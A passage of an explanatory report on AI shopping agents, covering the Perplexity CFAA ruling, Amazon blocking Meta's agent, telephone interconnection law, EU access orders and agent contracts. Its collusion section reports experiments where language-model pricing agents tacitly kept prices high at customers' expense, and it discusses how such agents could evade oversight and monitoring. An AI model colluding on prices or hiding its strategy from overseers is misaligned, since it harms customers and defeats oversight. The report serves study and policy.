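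The August ruling is a precedent for federal courts in the nine western states of the Ninth Circuit, and it was the first by any federal appeals court on agents and the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Other federal appeals courts can disagree with it, and California's courts have final authority over the Californian law. The ruling is also narrow. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges did not rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing a website. They also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law.

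Contract law may matter most of these. hiQ won its argument about hacking in April 2022, but in November a judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. It settled the next month, accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site. Amazon could also sue for breach of contract, and Constantin reports that its amended complaint relies on contract law. To win, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself accepted its terms, or that Perplexity is legally responsible for leading customers to break them.

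### Amazon blocks Meta's agent

Amazon has meanwhile tried blocking another company's agent, which is faster than going to court. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an assistant that could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

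Amazon's complaints were much the same as before. It said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta had already said that users' passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them but not see them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that answers the complaint about login details, because Meta may still hold passwords that Muse can't see.

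The August ruling concerned whether Amazon could get a court to stop Perplexity. It did not order Amazon to let any agent in, so Amazon could still block agents itself. A block takes effect within hours and needs no proof of harm, but it lasts only until the other company finds a way round it, as Amazon says Perplexity did in 2025. Meta may be less willing to evade a block because it does other business with Amazon. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

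A small developer whose agent Amazon turns away has little bargaining power. It could try to disguise the agent and risk a contract claim, or tell its users to shop elsewhere. It would need a law that obliges a company to deal with its rivals, as telephone companies have long had to do, to get in openly against Amazon's wishes.

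## Interconnection agreements: rivals required to connect, and rivals free to refuse

Since 1996, American law has required established telephone companies to connect their networks to those of competitors. The law sets a timetable for negotiating the terms, and a public body settles any that the companies can't agree on. Internet networks can refuse to connect to each other, and in October 2005 two of them left millions of users unable to reach part of the internet while they argued about money.

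### Why a new telephone company needs its rival

Suppose one company owns all 100,000 telephone lines in a town, and a new company signs up 100 customers. If the two networks don't connect, each of the new company's customers can call only 99 people, while the established company's customers lose almost nothing. The established company could therefore keep the newcomer out by refusing to connect, or by asking a price the newcomer can't pay.

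Congress addressed this in 1996 by adding sections 251 and 252 to the Communications Act. Section 251 requires every telephone company to connect with the others, directly or indirectly. It places heavier duties on incumbents, the companies that already ran the local networks. An incumbent must let a competitor connect at any technically feasible point, provide the same quality of connection it gives itself, and charge reasonable, nondiscriminatory rates. Both sides must negotiate in good faith.

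Section 252 contains the procedure. The deadlines below come from the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, and the dates assume a competitor makes its request on 1 January 2027. A state commission regulates telephone companies in its state.

| Step | Time allowed | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor asks the incumbent to negotiate | Day 0 | 1 January |
| Either company asks the state commission to mediate (optional) | Any time during the negotiation | |
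| Either company asks the commission to arbitrate | Days 135 to 160 | 16 May to 10 June |
| The other company responds | 25 days after the petition | 5 July at the latest |
| Commission decides the open issues | Nine months after the request | 1 October |
| Commission approves or rejects the resulting agreement | 30 days after receiving it | 31 October, if it arrives on 1 October |

Before arbitration, the companies can agree on almost anything, including terms that depart from section 251's detailed standards. The commission can reject a negotiated agreement only if it discriminates against another telephone company or conflicts with the public interest.

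A company that asks for arbitration must give the commission the relevant documents and explain which issues remain open and each side's position on them. The commission decides only the issues the two companies raise. It bases connection rates on cost and may add a reasonable profit. If a company withholds information, the commission can use the best information available from any source, so an incumbent that hides its costs risks a rate based on its competitor's estimate of them.

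If the state commission fails to act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, takes over the case. A company that dislikes the outcome can ask a federal district court to decide whether the agreement meets the Act's requirements.

Approved agreements are public, and an incumbent must offer the same terms to any other telephone company that asks. A small company can therefore adopt an agreement that took a larger competitor nine months to obtain.

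These agreements also cover everyday faults. Under AT&T's standard terms, for example, each company gives the other a 24-hour telephone number for network traffic problems. For disputes, each company appoints a knowledgeable representative, and the two try to settle before either company starts formal proceedings. Handling faults and disputes separately is sensible because engineers can restore service at night without first agreeing who should pay.

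### Level 3 disconnects Cogent

Level 3 and Cogent were peers, so neither charged the other for traffic. In 2005 Level 3 reviewed its peering arrangements and decided this one was unfair because Cogent was sending Level 3 far more traffic than it received in return. The contract allowed termination on 60 days' notice. According to Level 3's *The carrier explains its decision to drop its peering relationship with Cogent* (2005), the company sent termination letters on 18 July and 31 August and offered to discuss other commercial terms, but Cogent refused.

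Level 3 stopped exchanging traffic at 5:30 a.m. on 5 October, according to a notice from Cogent that a customer posted on the NANOG mailing list. (Level 3 gives the date as 6 October.) Cogent said it had complied with the agreement. It left its side of the connection open and made a special offer to Level 3 customers who had no other provider.

Customers connected only to Level 3 could no longer reach customers connected only to Cogent, although both groups could still reach most of the internet. Light Reading's *Level 3, Cogent Kiss & Peer Up* (2005) reports that the break affected millions of users. Traffic could have travelled through a third network, but somebody would have had to pay that network to carry it. Level 3 thought Cogent should pay, and accused Cogent of making no preparations and not warning its customers.

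The break lasted from Wednesday to Friday, as Charny (2005) reported in *Cogent-Level 3 Peering Spat Ends*. Level 3 reconnected only until 9 November, because users were suffering through no fault of their own. On 28 October the companies announced a new agreement. They would still exchange traffic for free, but with limits on its volume and characteristics and a penalty for any disproportionate traffic that wasn't corrected. Each also promised to give notice before disconnecting again. Level 3's chief executive, Jim Crowe, apologised to both companies' customers.

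One operator on the NANOG list thought the companies had reached agreement because each now knew how much pain the other would accept. Another replied that they must have known this beforehand. Cogent had let its network separate from others more than once, and nobody sends a termination letter without being willing to disconnect. If the second operator was right, neither company learned anything from the two days that customers went without service.

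Some of these disputes last for more than a decade. In 2009 Hurricane Electric, another large network, presented a cake with icing that asked Cogent to exchange traffic over IPv6, the newer kind of internet address. More than ten years later, the two networks still weren't doing so, and customers who relied on only one of them could not reach the other's customers over IPv6. Most people never noticed, because almost every website also had an older IPv4 address. The dispute probably lasted so long partly because neither company was losing many customers over it.

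### What a deadline and an outside decider change

Suppose an incumbent spends 0.2 cents a minute to complete a competitor's calls, and the competitor could pay up to 2 cents and still break even. Without a regulator, they could agree on any price in between, but the incumbent can wait much longer for a deal than a competitor with 100 customers, and may even prefer not to make one.

Now suppose both companies expect the state commission to set the price at 0.3 cents a minute, and arbitration would cost each of them the equivalent of 0.1 cents a minute. The competitor would agree to pay up to 0.4 cents rather than go to arbitration, and the incumbent would accept as little as 0.2 cents. The prospect of a ruling has shrunk the gap between the highest and lowest acceptable prices from 1.8 cents to 0.2 cents before anyone files a petition.

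The deadline matters because each month of delay in connecting keeps a competitor out of the market. Level 3 and Cogent also had a deadline, and settled 12 days before it. But Level 3 had set that deadline itself, and both companies' customers would have suffered if the talks had failed.

Level 3 and Cogent could manage without a regulator because each had many customers whom the other's customers wanted to reach. A new telephone company has no such leverage, so the case for requiring companies to connect is strongest when one side needs the connection much more than the other. Amazon and Meta may be able to settle their dispute over Meta's shopping agent by themselves, but a start-up that Amazon turns away has as little leverage as a new telephone company.

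### The costs of forcing companies to connect

Section 252's nine-month deadline applies to the state commission but not to the courts. In Massachusetts, the competitor Global NAPs asked for arbitration after its negotiations with Verizon failed. The state commission decided the case in December 2002 and issued a further order in February 2003. Global NAPs challenged that order in federal district court, lost, and appealed. The appeals court did not rule in *Global Naps Inc v. Verizon New England Inc* until 2005. A large incumbent can pay for years of litigation more easily than a new company can.

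Requiring a company to connect with its rivals can also weaken its incentive to build, because they share the benefits of a better network without having taken the risk. ICLE (2026), a research centre for law and economics, similarly complains that under the telephone rules, payments between companies reward those that keep older technology, even when an upgrade would help their customers.

In October 2025 the FCC proposed to stop enforcing the incumbents' special duty to connect. According to an FCC fact sheet, enforcement would end on 31 December 2028, and the FCC is asking what rules, if any, should replace the duty for calls that use internet technology. INCOMPAS (2026), an association of competing networks, replied that the FCC can't drop the old framework without replacing it, because even the incumbents accept that some framework is needed. The proposal was still pending in March 2026,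 according to CCMI's *FCC ELIMINATES RULES DELAYING REMOVAL OF COPPER NETWORKS* (2026).

### The EU makes Meta readmit rival assistants

The European Commission has begun to require companies to open their products to AI assistants that use them to reach people. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, lets businesses link their own software to it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke used this link to chat with people (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms that banned general-purpose assistants other than its own.

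The Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December and warned Meta in February that it might impose temporary measures. Meta then offered paid access in March and a free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. Meta had a new reason to compromise because the Commission could impose its own terms if the offers fell short.

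On 9 June 2026, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore rivals' free access to WhatsApp on the terms that had applied before the ban. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission described Meta's fee as equivalent in practice to the ban and warned that competition could suffer irreparable harm before the investigation ends. It also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

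The order came 237 days after Meta introduced the ban, slightly less than section 252's nine months. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover.

Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That objection is reasonable for OpenAI but weaker for Luzia. One possible compromise is a fee based on cost plus a reasonable profit, as in the telephone rules. Setting that fee would first require working out what rival assistants cost WhatsApp, so restoring the old terms was much quicker.

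### Google has to open Android

A second EU decision concerns what an assistant can do on an Android phone. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms, requires Google to give competing services the same access to Android that its own services have. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must do this, free of charge, for 11 features, including waking an assistant by voice, using what is on the screen and operating other apps (*Alphabet specification proceedings*).

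One of the features, screen automation, lets an assistant open a supermarket's app in a separate virtual window and fill a basket while the user does something else. When the Commission made its decision, only Google's own services, such as its Gemini assistant, could do this on Android. Google has until 1 August 2027 to open the features to rivals, and it has an extra year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

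In *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*, Siddiqui (2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions risks a security catastrophe. This concern is legitimate, because an assistant that can operate a user's apps can do far more damage than one that only answers questions.

The decision lets Google set objective security and privacy conditions for the five most sensitive features, including screen automation. Google can't add commercial conditions, and it will share the job of certifying assistants with independent third parties. Each applicant must get an answer within four weeks. This seems better than Amazon's arrangement, in which Amazon alone decides which agents are safe. But Google still has considerable influence, and Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* notes that the final decision gave back some of the control that the Commission's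 April draft had taken away.

The decision is legally binding and Google can challenge it in court, but fines would require a separate investigation, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

The usual worry that access rules discourage investment applies here too, because Google must share any new function of these features as soon as its own services can use it. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, argues that the rules could instead strengthen incentives to innovate. That is plausible too, because rivals have more reason to build a good assistant if it can reach Android users.

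The decision binds Google but not the companies behind the apps. A rival assistant may gain the right to open a supermarket's app on an Android phone, but the supermarket could still block the assistant.

### What two companies should agree before their agents deal

Companies whose agents already trade with each other need to agree in advance what happens when something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with shared definitions of terms such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". If a supplier counts servers as delivered when they leave its warehouse, and the buyer only when they arrive, one agent can record a delivery as on time while the other records it as late.

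They also recommend joint tests in a shared environment that resembles real use, since neither company can inspect the other's agent. A company could test against its own imitation of the other's agent, but the results would depend on its guesses about how the real one works.

The agreement should also set out an authoritative procedure for resolving disputes. Otherwise, each company can insist that its own agent acted correctly, and nobody can begin to fix the problem. For high-value deals, Reid and colleagues want the companies to specify the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and a cancellation period beforehand. They also want the companies to agree in advance how to respond jointly to a data leak.

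The clauses below sketch such an agreement for the server buyer and its supplier, with illustrative figures. The evidence clause draws on section 252, and the disconnection clause on the Level 3 and Cogent dispute.

| Clause | What the companies could agree |
|---|---|
| Definitions | "Delivery" means that the servers have reached the buyer's address and its staff have signed for them. |
| Authority | The supplier's agent checks the buyer's current spending limit immediately before accepting an order. An order above that limit is void. |
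| Confirmation | Each agent sends a summary of the items, price and delivery date. The order binds nobody until the summaries match. |
| Cancellation | Either company can cancel an order above $5,000 within 24 hours. |
| Testing | The agents complete a joint test before their first real order, and another whenever either company changes its agent's model or permissions. |
| Faults | Each company provides a telephone number that reaches, at any hour, a person who can halt its agent. |
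| Data leaks | A company that finds a leak tells the other within 24 hours, and both follow a response plan they have already rehearsed. |
| Evidence | Each company signs its agent's records and keeps them for two years. If one withholds its records, the arbitrator can rely on the other's. |
| Disputes | Staff have five working days to reach a settlement, and senior managers have another ten. A named arbitrator then decides within 30 days. |
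| Disconnection | Either company can suspend dealings immediately over a security threat. Otherwise it gives 60 days' notice and completes confirmed orders. |
| Losses | Each company answers to the other for its own agent, whoever built it, up to an agreed maximum. |

These clauses would probably have stopped the mistaken server order, in which the buyer's agent missed a lowered spending limit. The supplier's agent would have asked for the current limit and refused the order. If the buyer's system had wrongly returned the old limit, the buyer could still have cancelled the next morning.

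Under the losses clause, the supplier would not have to work out which of the companies behind the buyer's agent caused a mistake. The supplier would claim from the buyer, and the buyer could then claim from its software provider under their own contract.

Some clauses would need more work. With a free cancellation period, a buyer's agent could order from five suppliers and cancel the four most expensive orders the next day, so suppliers would probably want a cancellation fee. A company could also avoid giving 60 days' notice by calling a price dispute a security threat. The agreement could require written reasons for any immediate suspension and let the arbitrator award costs if those reasons turn out to be false.

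An agreement this detailed makes sense for two companies that trade often, but not for every pair that might trade. If 1,000 companies each wanted an agreement with every other, they would need 499,500 agreements. A trade association could publish a standard version for companies to adopt, much as small telephone companies adopt approved agreements. A marketplace could instead include the clauses in its terms, so each company would sign only once.

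## Price collusion between agents of competing firms

A dispute procedure starts when somebody complains, but nobody may complain about collusion. Reid and colleagues note that the companies that deployed the agents usually gain from it. The companies' customers can't see what they would have paid if the agents had competed. A seller that reviews its agent's results will find healthy margins and have little reason to investigate.

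Unlike the booksellers' runaway textbook price, a collusive price is profitable for the sellers. Each seller keeps to it even though a small cut would win customers from the others. Economists usually explain this restraint by what would happen after the cut.

### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two suppliers sell identical servers, and customers buy from the cheaper one. At the monopoly price, which a seller without rivals would choose, the two share a profit of $100,000 a month. If one charges a dollar less, it gets nearly all of the $100,000 that month. The other then permanently cuts its price to cost, and neither makes a profit again.

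Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how much the supplier values later profit. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next month is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the month after is worth 81 cents. With a monthly monopoly profit of M, sharing it forever is worth

M/2 + δM/2 + δ²M/2 + … = M / (2(1 − δ)).

Undercutting earns M once. Sharing is at least as good if M / (2(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.9, sharing is worth $500,000 and undercutting $100,000, so the supplier keeps its price up. At 0.4, sharing is worth only about $83,000, so the supplier undercuts.

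With n sellers, each one's share falls to M/n, but undercutting still brings in M. If the rivals take k months to react, the undercutter collects M in each of those months, worth M(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) in total. Sharing is at least as profitable only if δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which collusion can last.

| Sellers | Rivals react after 1 month | After 2 months | After 6 months |
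|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more general threshold for two sellers, (D − C) / (D − N), where D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding and N the profit from ordinary competition. They also allow for rivals that may miss a price cut. In the server example, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if the rival notices only half of all cuts.

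Real companies usually meet these thresholds easily. A company that discounts future profit by 10% a year would gain from undercutting a single rival only if the rival took more than seven years to react. With nine rivals, the delay would have to be more than about 13 months. Agents can check each other's prices every few minutes. But sellers patient enough to collude won't necessarily do so. Competing every month is also stable, because no seller gains by raising its price alone. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the theory identifies which outcomes sellers can sustain but doesn't predict which one they will reach. To find that out, researchers have put pricing agents into simulated markets.

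### From learning programs to language models

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) ran the best-known early experiment, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps updating its estimate of the long-term profit from each price and gradually favours the prices with the highest estimates. Two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not exchange messages and nobody had told them to cooperate. When one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both later returned to the high price.

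Most later studies reuse their simulated market. The sellers' products differ slightly, so a price cut wins some of the rivals' customers but not all. With two sellers and a cost of $1 per unit, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92.

Many economists doubted that companies would use Q-learning programs to set prices, because the programs need long and costly training and rivals can exploit them. Language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

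The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, but how far above depended on small differences in the wording of their instructions. One version told them to explore different strategies and avoid any that would undermine profitability. Another reminded them that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." Prices averaged $1.69 with the reminder and were substantially higher without it, in some runs above even the monopoly price. The reminder added no new information, since agents given either version answered correctly every time the researchers asked whether a lower price sells more.

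Fish and colleagues then tried to make the agents less patient by adding a statement to the second version that earlier profit is always better than later profit. According to the theory, this should weaken collusion, but prices again averaged $1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often than before. A company could easily write either version without thinking of collusion, and a regulator reading the instructions could not have predicted the prices.

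Concern about price wars was part of the reason the agents set high prices. When the researchers rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, whose prices averaged $1.79, so the problem persisted after two years of progress in the models.

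### When the rivals use different developers' models

Competing companies may well buy agents from different developers. These agents might collude less than agents from the same developer, because they could be harder for each other to predict.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this with the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. In each market, four sellers competed for 200 rounds without exchanging messages. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two sellers from each of two models, and one had all four models. Lee tested every model and every pair, and ran each market 20 times. With four sellers, the competitive price falls to $1.33 and the monopoly price rises to $2.05.

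In the table, a profit index of 0 means the sellers earned the competitive profit, and 1 means they earned the full monopoly profit. A negative index can mean that prices were too low, or so high that customers stopped buying.

| Models behind the four sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
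| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

Using different developers' models did not reliably prevent collusion. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude together came closer to a monopoly than either did alone. The market with one of each model had the most competitive prices and is the best evidence that variety helps. The results for individual pairs are weaker, because none remains statistically significant after Lee's main correction for testing seven mixtures.

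Lee traces much of the pattern to opening prices. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds until most agents mostly stopped reacting, so a market that started high tended to stay high. This differs somewhat from collusion in theory, where sellers avoid undercutting each other because they expect punishment. After round 30, a Gemini agent that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price only 22% of the time. The DeepSeek agents profited from this by charging about six cents less than Gemini's. They reached an index of 0.87 in that market, while the Gemini agents, which had kept the price up, reached 0.59.

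The GPT agents' results show why profit is a poor measure of harm. The agents earned less than competing sellers would have, but only because their prices had drifted far above the monopoly price, which left customers worse off than under a cartel.

A second study across developers, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026), had similar results. It paired models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in a market where two sellers choose quantities instead of prices. By Lee's account, mixed pairs colluded about as much as matching ones. Telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference, but enforcing the rule from outside reduced collusion.

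Keppo and colleagues are more optimistic that variety among agents reduces collusion, but they varied the agents' patience, access to price data, and model size rather than their developer. Two copies of a DeepSeek model, told to value the future at a discount factor of 0.95, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one copy gave no weight to future rounds, and to 7% when one had no access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one did little to reduce collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one's pricing.

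They also report that collusion weakens with more sellers, with prices 36% above the competitive price for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. These figures overstate the decline because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47. Four sellers averaged $1.63, about 23% above their own competitive price of $1.33, and that markup is no lower than with two sellers. Five sellers were still about 15% above their competitive price, which is $1.31 by the same formula.

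### Objections to the simulations

Some economists doubt that the Q-learning programs were colluding. According to Lee's survey of the debate, separate studies by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showed that prices can stay high simply because the programs stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. This objection has less force against Fish and colleagues' results, because their experiment with altered notes showed that worry about retaliation did raise prices. But it may apply to Lee's agents, many of which stopped adjusting early and seldom retaliated.

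The markets are also very simple. Fish and colleagues got similar results when they made demand fluctuate at random and when they gave one seller a better product. But no new seller could enter these markets, while high margins in a real market attract competitors. Real agents may also have more ways to collude than simulated ones. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which agents could send messages and used them to collude.

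The results depend on how a company sets up its agent, which is a harder objection to answer. Bichler and colleagues found that agents choosing a price every round, with a full record of their rival's prices, could keep prices high even when the products were identical. Agents that updated their strategy only every 25 rounds, from a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price. The second setup is also cheaper to run, so some companies may choose it anyway.

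The best evidence of algorithmic collusion in a real market predates language models. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted it but not when only one had. Reid and colleagues put the increase at roughly 36% in places with two or three stations. These findings suggest that algorithmic collusion can happen outside the laboratory, though nobody has yet shown it among language-model agents in a real market.

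### American law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A seller that watches its rivals' prices and independently decides not to undercut them has made no agreement, so it generally breaks no law, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. A practical reason for this rule is that a court can order companies to stop discussing prices but can't sensibly order them to ignore prices that every customer can see.

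The agents in these experiments interacted only through their prices. If two companies deployed such agents in good faith, a prosecutor would have no agreement to prove, and customers would have no claim to the companies' extra profit.

The cases that have reached court concern software that collects confidential data from competitors, not collusion between competing firms' agents. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. ProPublica reported in 2022 that the software helped landlords set rents in a way that legal experts compared to a cartel, and the Justice Department later sued the company and several large landlords.

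RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the aim of the settlement as keeping competitively sensitive information out of the software's rent-setting. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and to train its models only on data at least 12 months old. It must also redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). By July the judge had also issued a final judgment on the landlord LivCor, as Mealey's reported in *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

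These terms suit RealPage's software but would not affect the agents in the experiments, which saw only their rivals' prices and their own results. Keppo and colleagues argue that their experiment on data access supports the case against RealPage, since prices fell when one seller could not see the other's past prices. But online shops publish their prices to everyone.

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers more kinds of data. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data, confidential or not, to influence a price. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing somebody into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. It also makes cases easier to start, because a complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the companies.

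If two server suppliers subscribed to the same pricing agent and it read both suppliers' posted prices, it would probably count as a common pricing algorithm, but a buyer would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. If the suppliers used agents from different vendors, they might not share an algorithm, so the law would have little bearing on Lee's mixed markets.

### Could the developer be the link between rivals?

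Competitors can form an illegal agreement without talking to each other, by working through an intermediary. Lawyers compare this to a wheel in which the intermediary is the hub, its separate contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and an understanding among the competitors is the rim. If the competitors have such an understanding, courts can treat the arrangement as price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. Otherwise, courts see ordinary contracts with a supplier and weigh the harm against the benefits.

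Recent rulings have depended on whether claimants alleged an agreement among the competing firms themselves. A court in Seattle let a case against the software company Yardi proceed in December 2024. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the claimants had not alleged an agreement among the hotels.

In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech in May 2026, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, considered a language model as the hub. He imagined two competitors that feed confidential data into the same pricing model and follow its recommendations. He thought there could be an agreement if each understood that its data would shape the other's recommendations. He noted that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so a model could carry information from one competitor to another. He stressed that he was not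 announcing a legal theory. The law firm A&O Shearman says that no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

By this reasoning, selling the same model to two rivals would not by itself make a developer a hub. Many companies rent models on terms that exclude their data from training, as Fish and colleagues did, so no data passes between the rivals. In Lee's experiment, four copies of Claude earned 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly because they behaved alike, without sharing confidential data. A developer would run a much greater risk if it advertised that its pricing agent would keep prices stable because competitors already use it, since customers who signed up for that reason would supply the rim, the agreement among competitors.

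A developer that has read these studies can foresee that its model may keep prices high, so it has reason to test the model and warn customers. But foreseeing a result is different from agreeing to it, and a court that ignored the difference could treat every supplier of a popular model as a member of a cartel. As Glad told his audience, "'The model did it' is not compliance," so the companies that deploy the agents can't rely on ignorance either.

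### Who could decide

Auditors could test agents before companies deploy them, but a pass would mean little if the agent had faced only copies of itself. DeepSeek's agents scored 0.24 among themselves and 0.87 alongside Gemini's. An auditor would have to test each agent against a range of rivals, in the setup its operator uses, and repeat the tests whenever a major rival changed its model.

*Oversight is Not Compliance*, a 2026 study, compared pricing agents' private notes, their public justifications and a form on which they disclosed their own conduct. The form was the most informative, but none of the three reliably revealed an agent's strategy, so oversight cannot rely only on reading what agents write.

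Reid and colleagues similarly conclude that monitoring messages is not enough, because agents can collude by watching prices without sending any messages. They recommend monitoring outcomes, such as prices that rise together or bids that reinforce one another, as well as logging messages and reasoning, since some agents state their plans openly. They also warn against training agents to avoid suspicious messages, which could teach them to collude in ways that are harder to detect.

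A marketplace is well placed to monitor outcomes because it sees every seller's prices. It can also prohibit conduct that the Sherman Act allows. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a marketplace bans price collusion in its terms, watches for matching price increases and automatically suspends the agents involved. The marketplace doesn't have to prove an agreement to collude, because the sellers accepted its terms when they joined.

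But the marketplace could easily suspend innocent sellers. If the sellers in Lee's market had costs of $1.74 instead of $1, they would charge about $2.05 while competing normally, the same price as a perfect cartel with costs of $1. To tell the two apart, the marketplace would need to know the sellers' costs, which they have good reason to keep from it, especially if it sells competing products itself. Suspending an agent may not lower the price either, since the seller's staff can leave it unchanged.

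Marketplaces can instead make undercutting more profitable. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied platforms that show cheaper sellers more prominently. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price from $2.05 to $1.50 while the others hold theirs raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, compared with 0.08 under ordinary competition. For that cut, Keppo and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 0.54. If the marketplace showed customers only the cheapest seller, choosing at random among ties, the market would work like the server example. The slightest undercut would win every sale, competition would drive profits to about zero, and the threshold for four sellers would rise to 0.75. Patient sellers would still exceed it, but an agent that tried a lower price would get a much bigger reward. Marketplaces could take this approach without a finding of guilt or information about costs.

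However, a marketplace may not want lower prices. In Lee's market, total sales revenue is about 20% higher at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, so a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale would earn more from collusion. Competition from other marketplaces might discourage it from allowing collusion, but a dominant marketplace would need outside supervision.

Competition authorities have no such stake, and they can compel companies to hand over their costs, logs and instructions. Glad argues that software makes cartels easier to prove because every query and change of settings leaves a record. The Justice Department also pays whistleblowers, and it made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. Engineers who built a tool to align competitors' prices could report it. But if agents start colluding without anyone's knowledge, nobody can report it, so an authority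 would have to look for suspicious prices itself or get the data from marketplaces.

An authority that found tacit collusion would still have no agreement to prosecute. Lawmakers could let it order changes to the agents without proof of an agreement, for example by requiring sellers to update their prices less often or to use a different setup. The authority would then not have to decide which seller was to blame, which is hard. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents that led prices up earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that followed, so a fine for leading would fall on a seller that had gained less.

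## Agent-to-agent protocols and the courts proposed for them

Agents from different developers need a shared format for requesting and returning work before they can trade. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) provides one but has no procedure for disputes. Two software companies have each drafted such a procedure, and in July 2026 a group of 27 companies launched an "Internet Court", in which language models decide who gets the disputed money.

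### How A2A works

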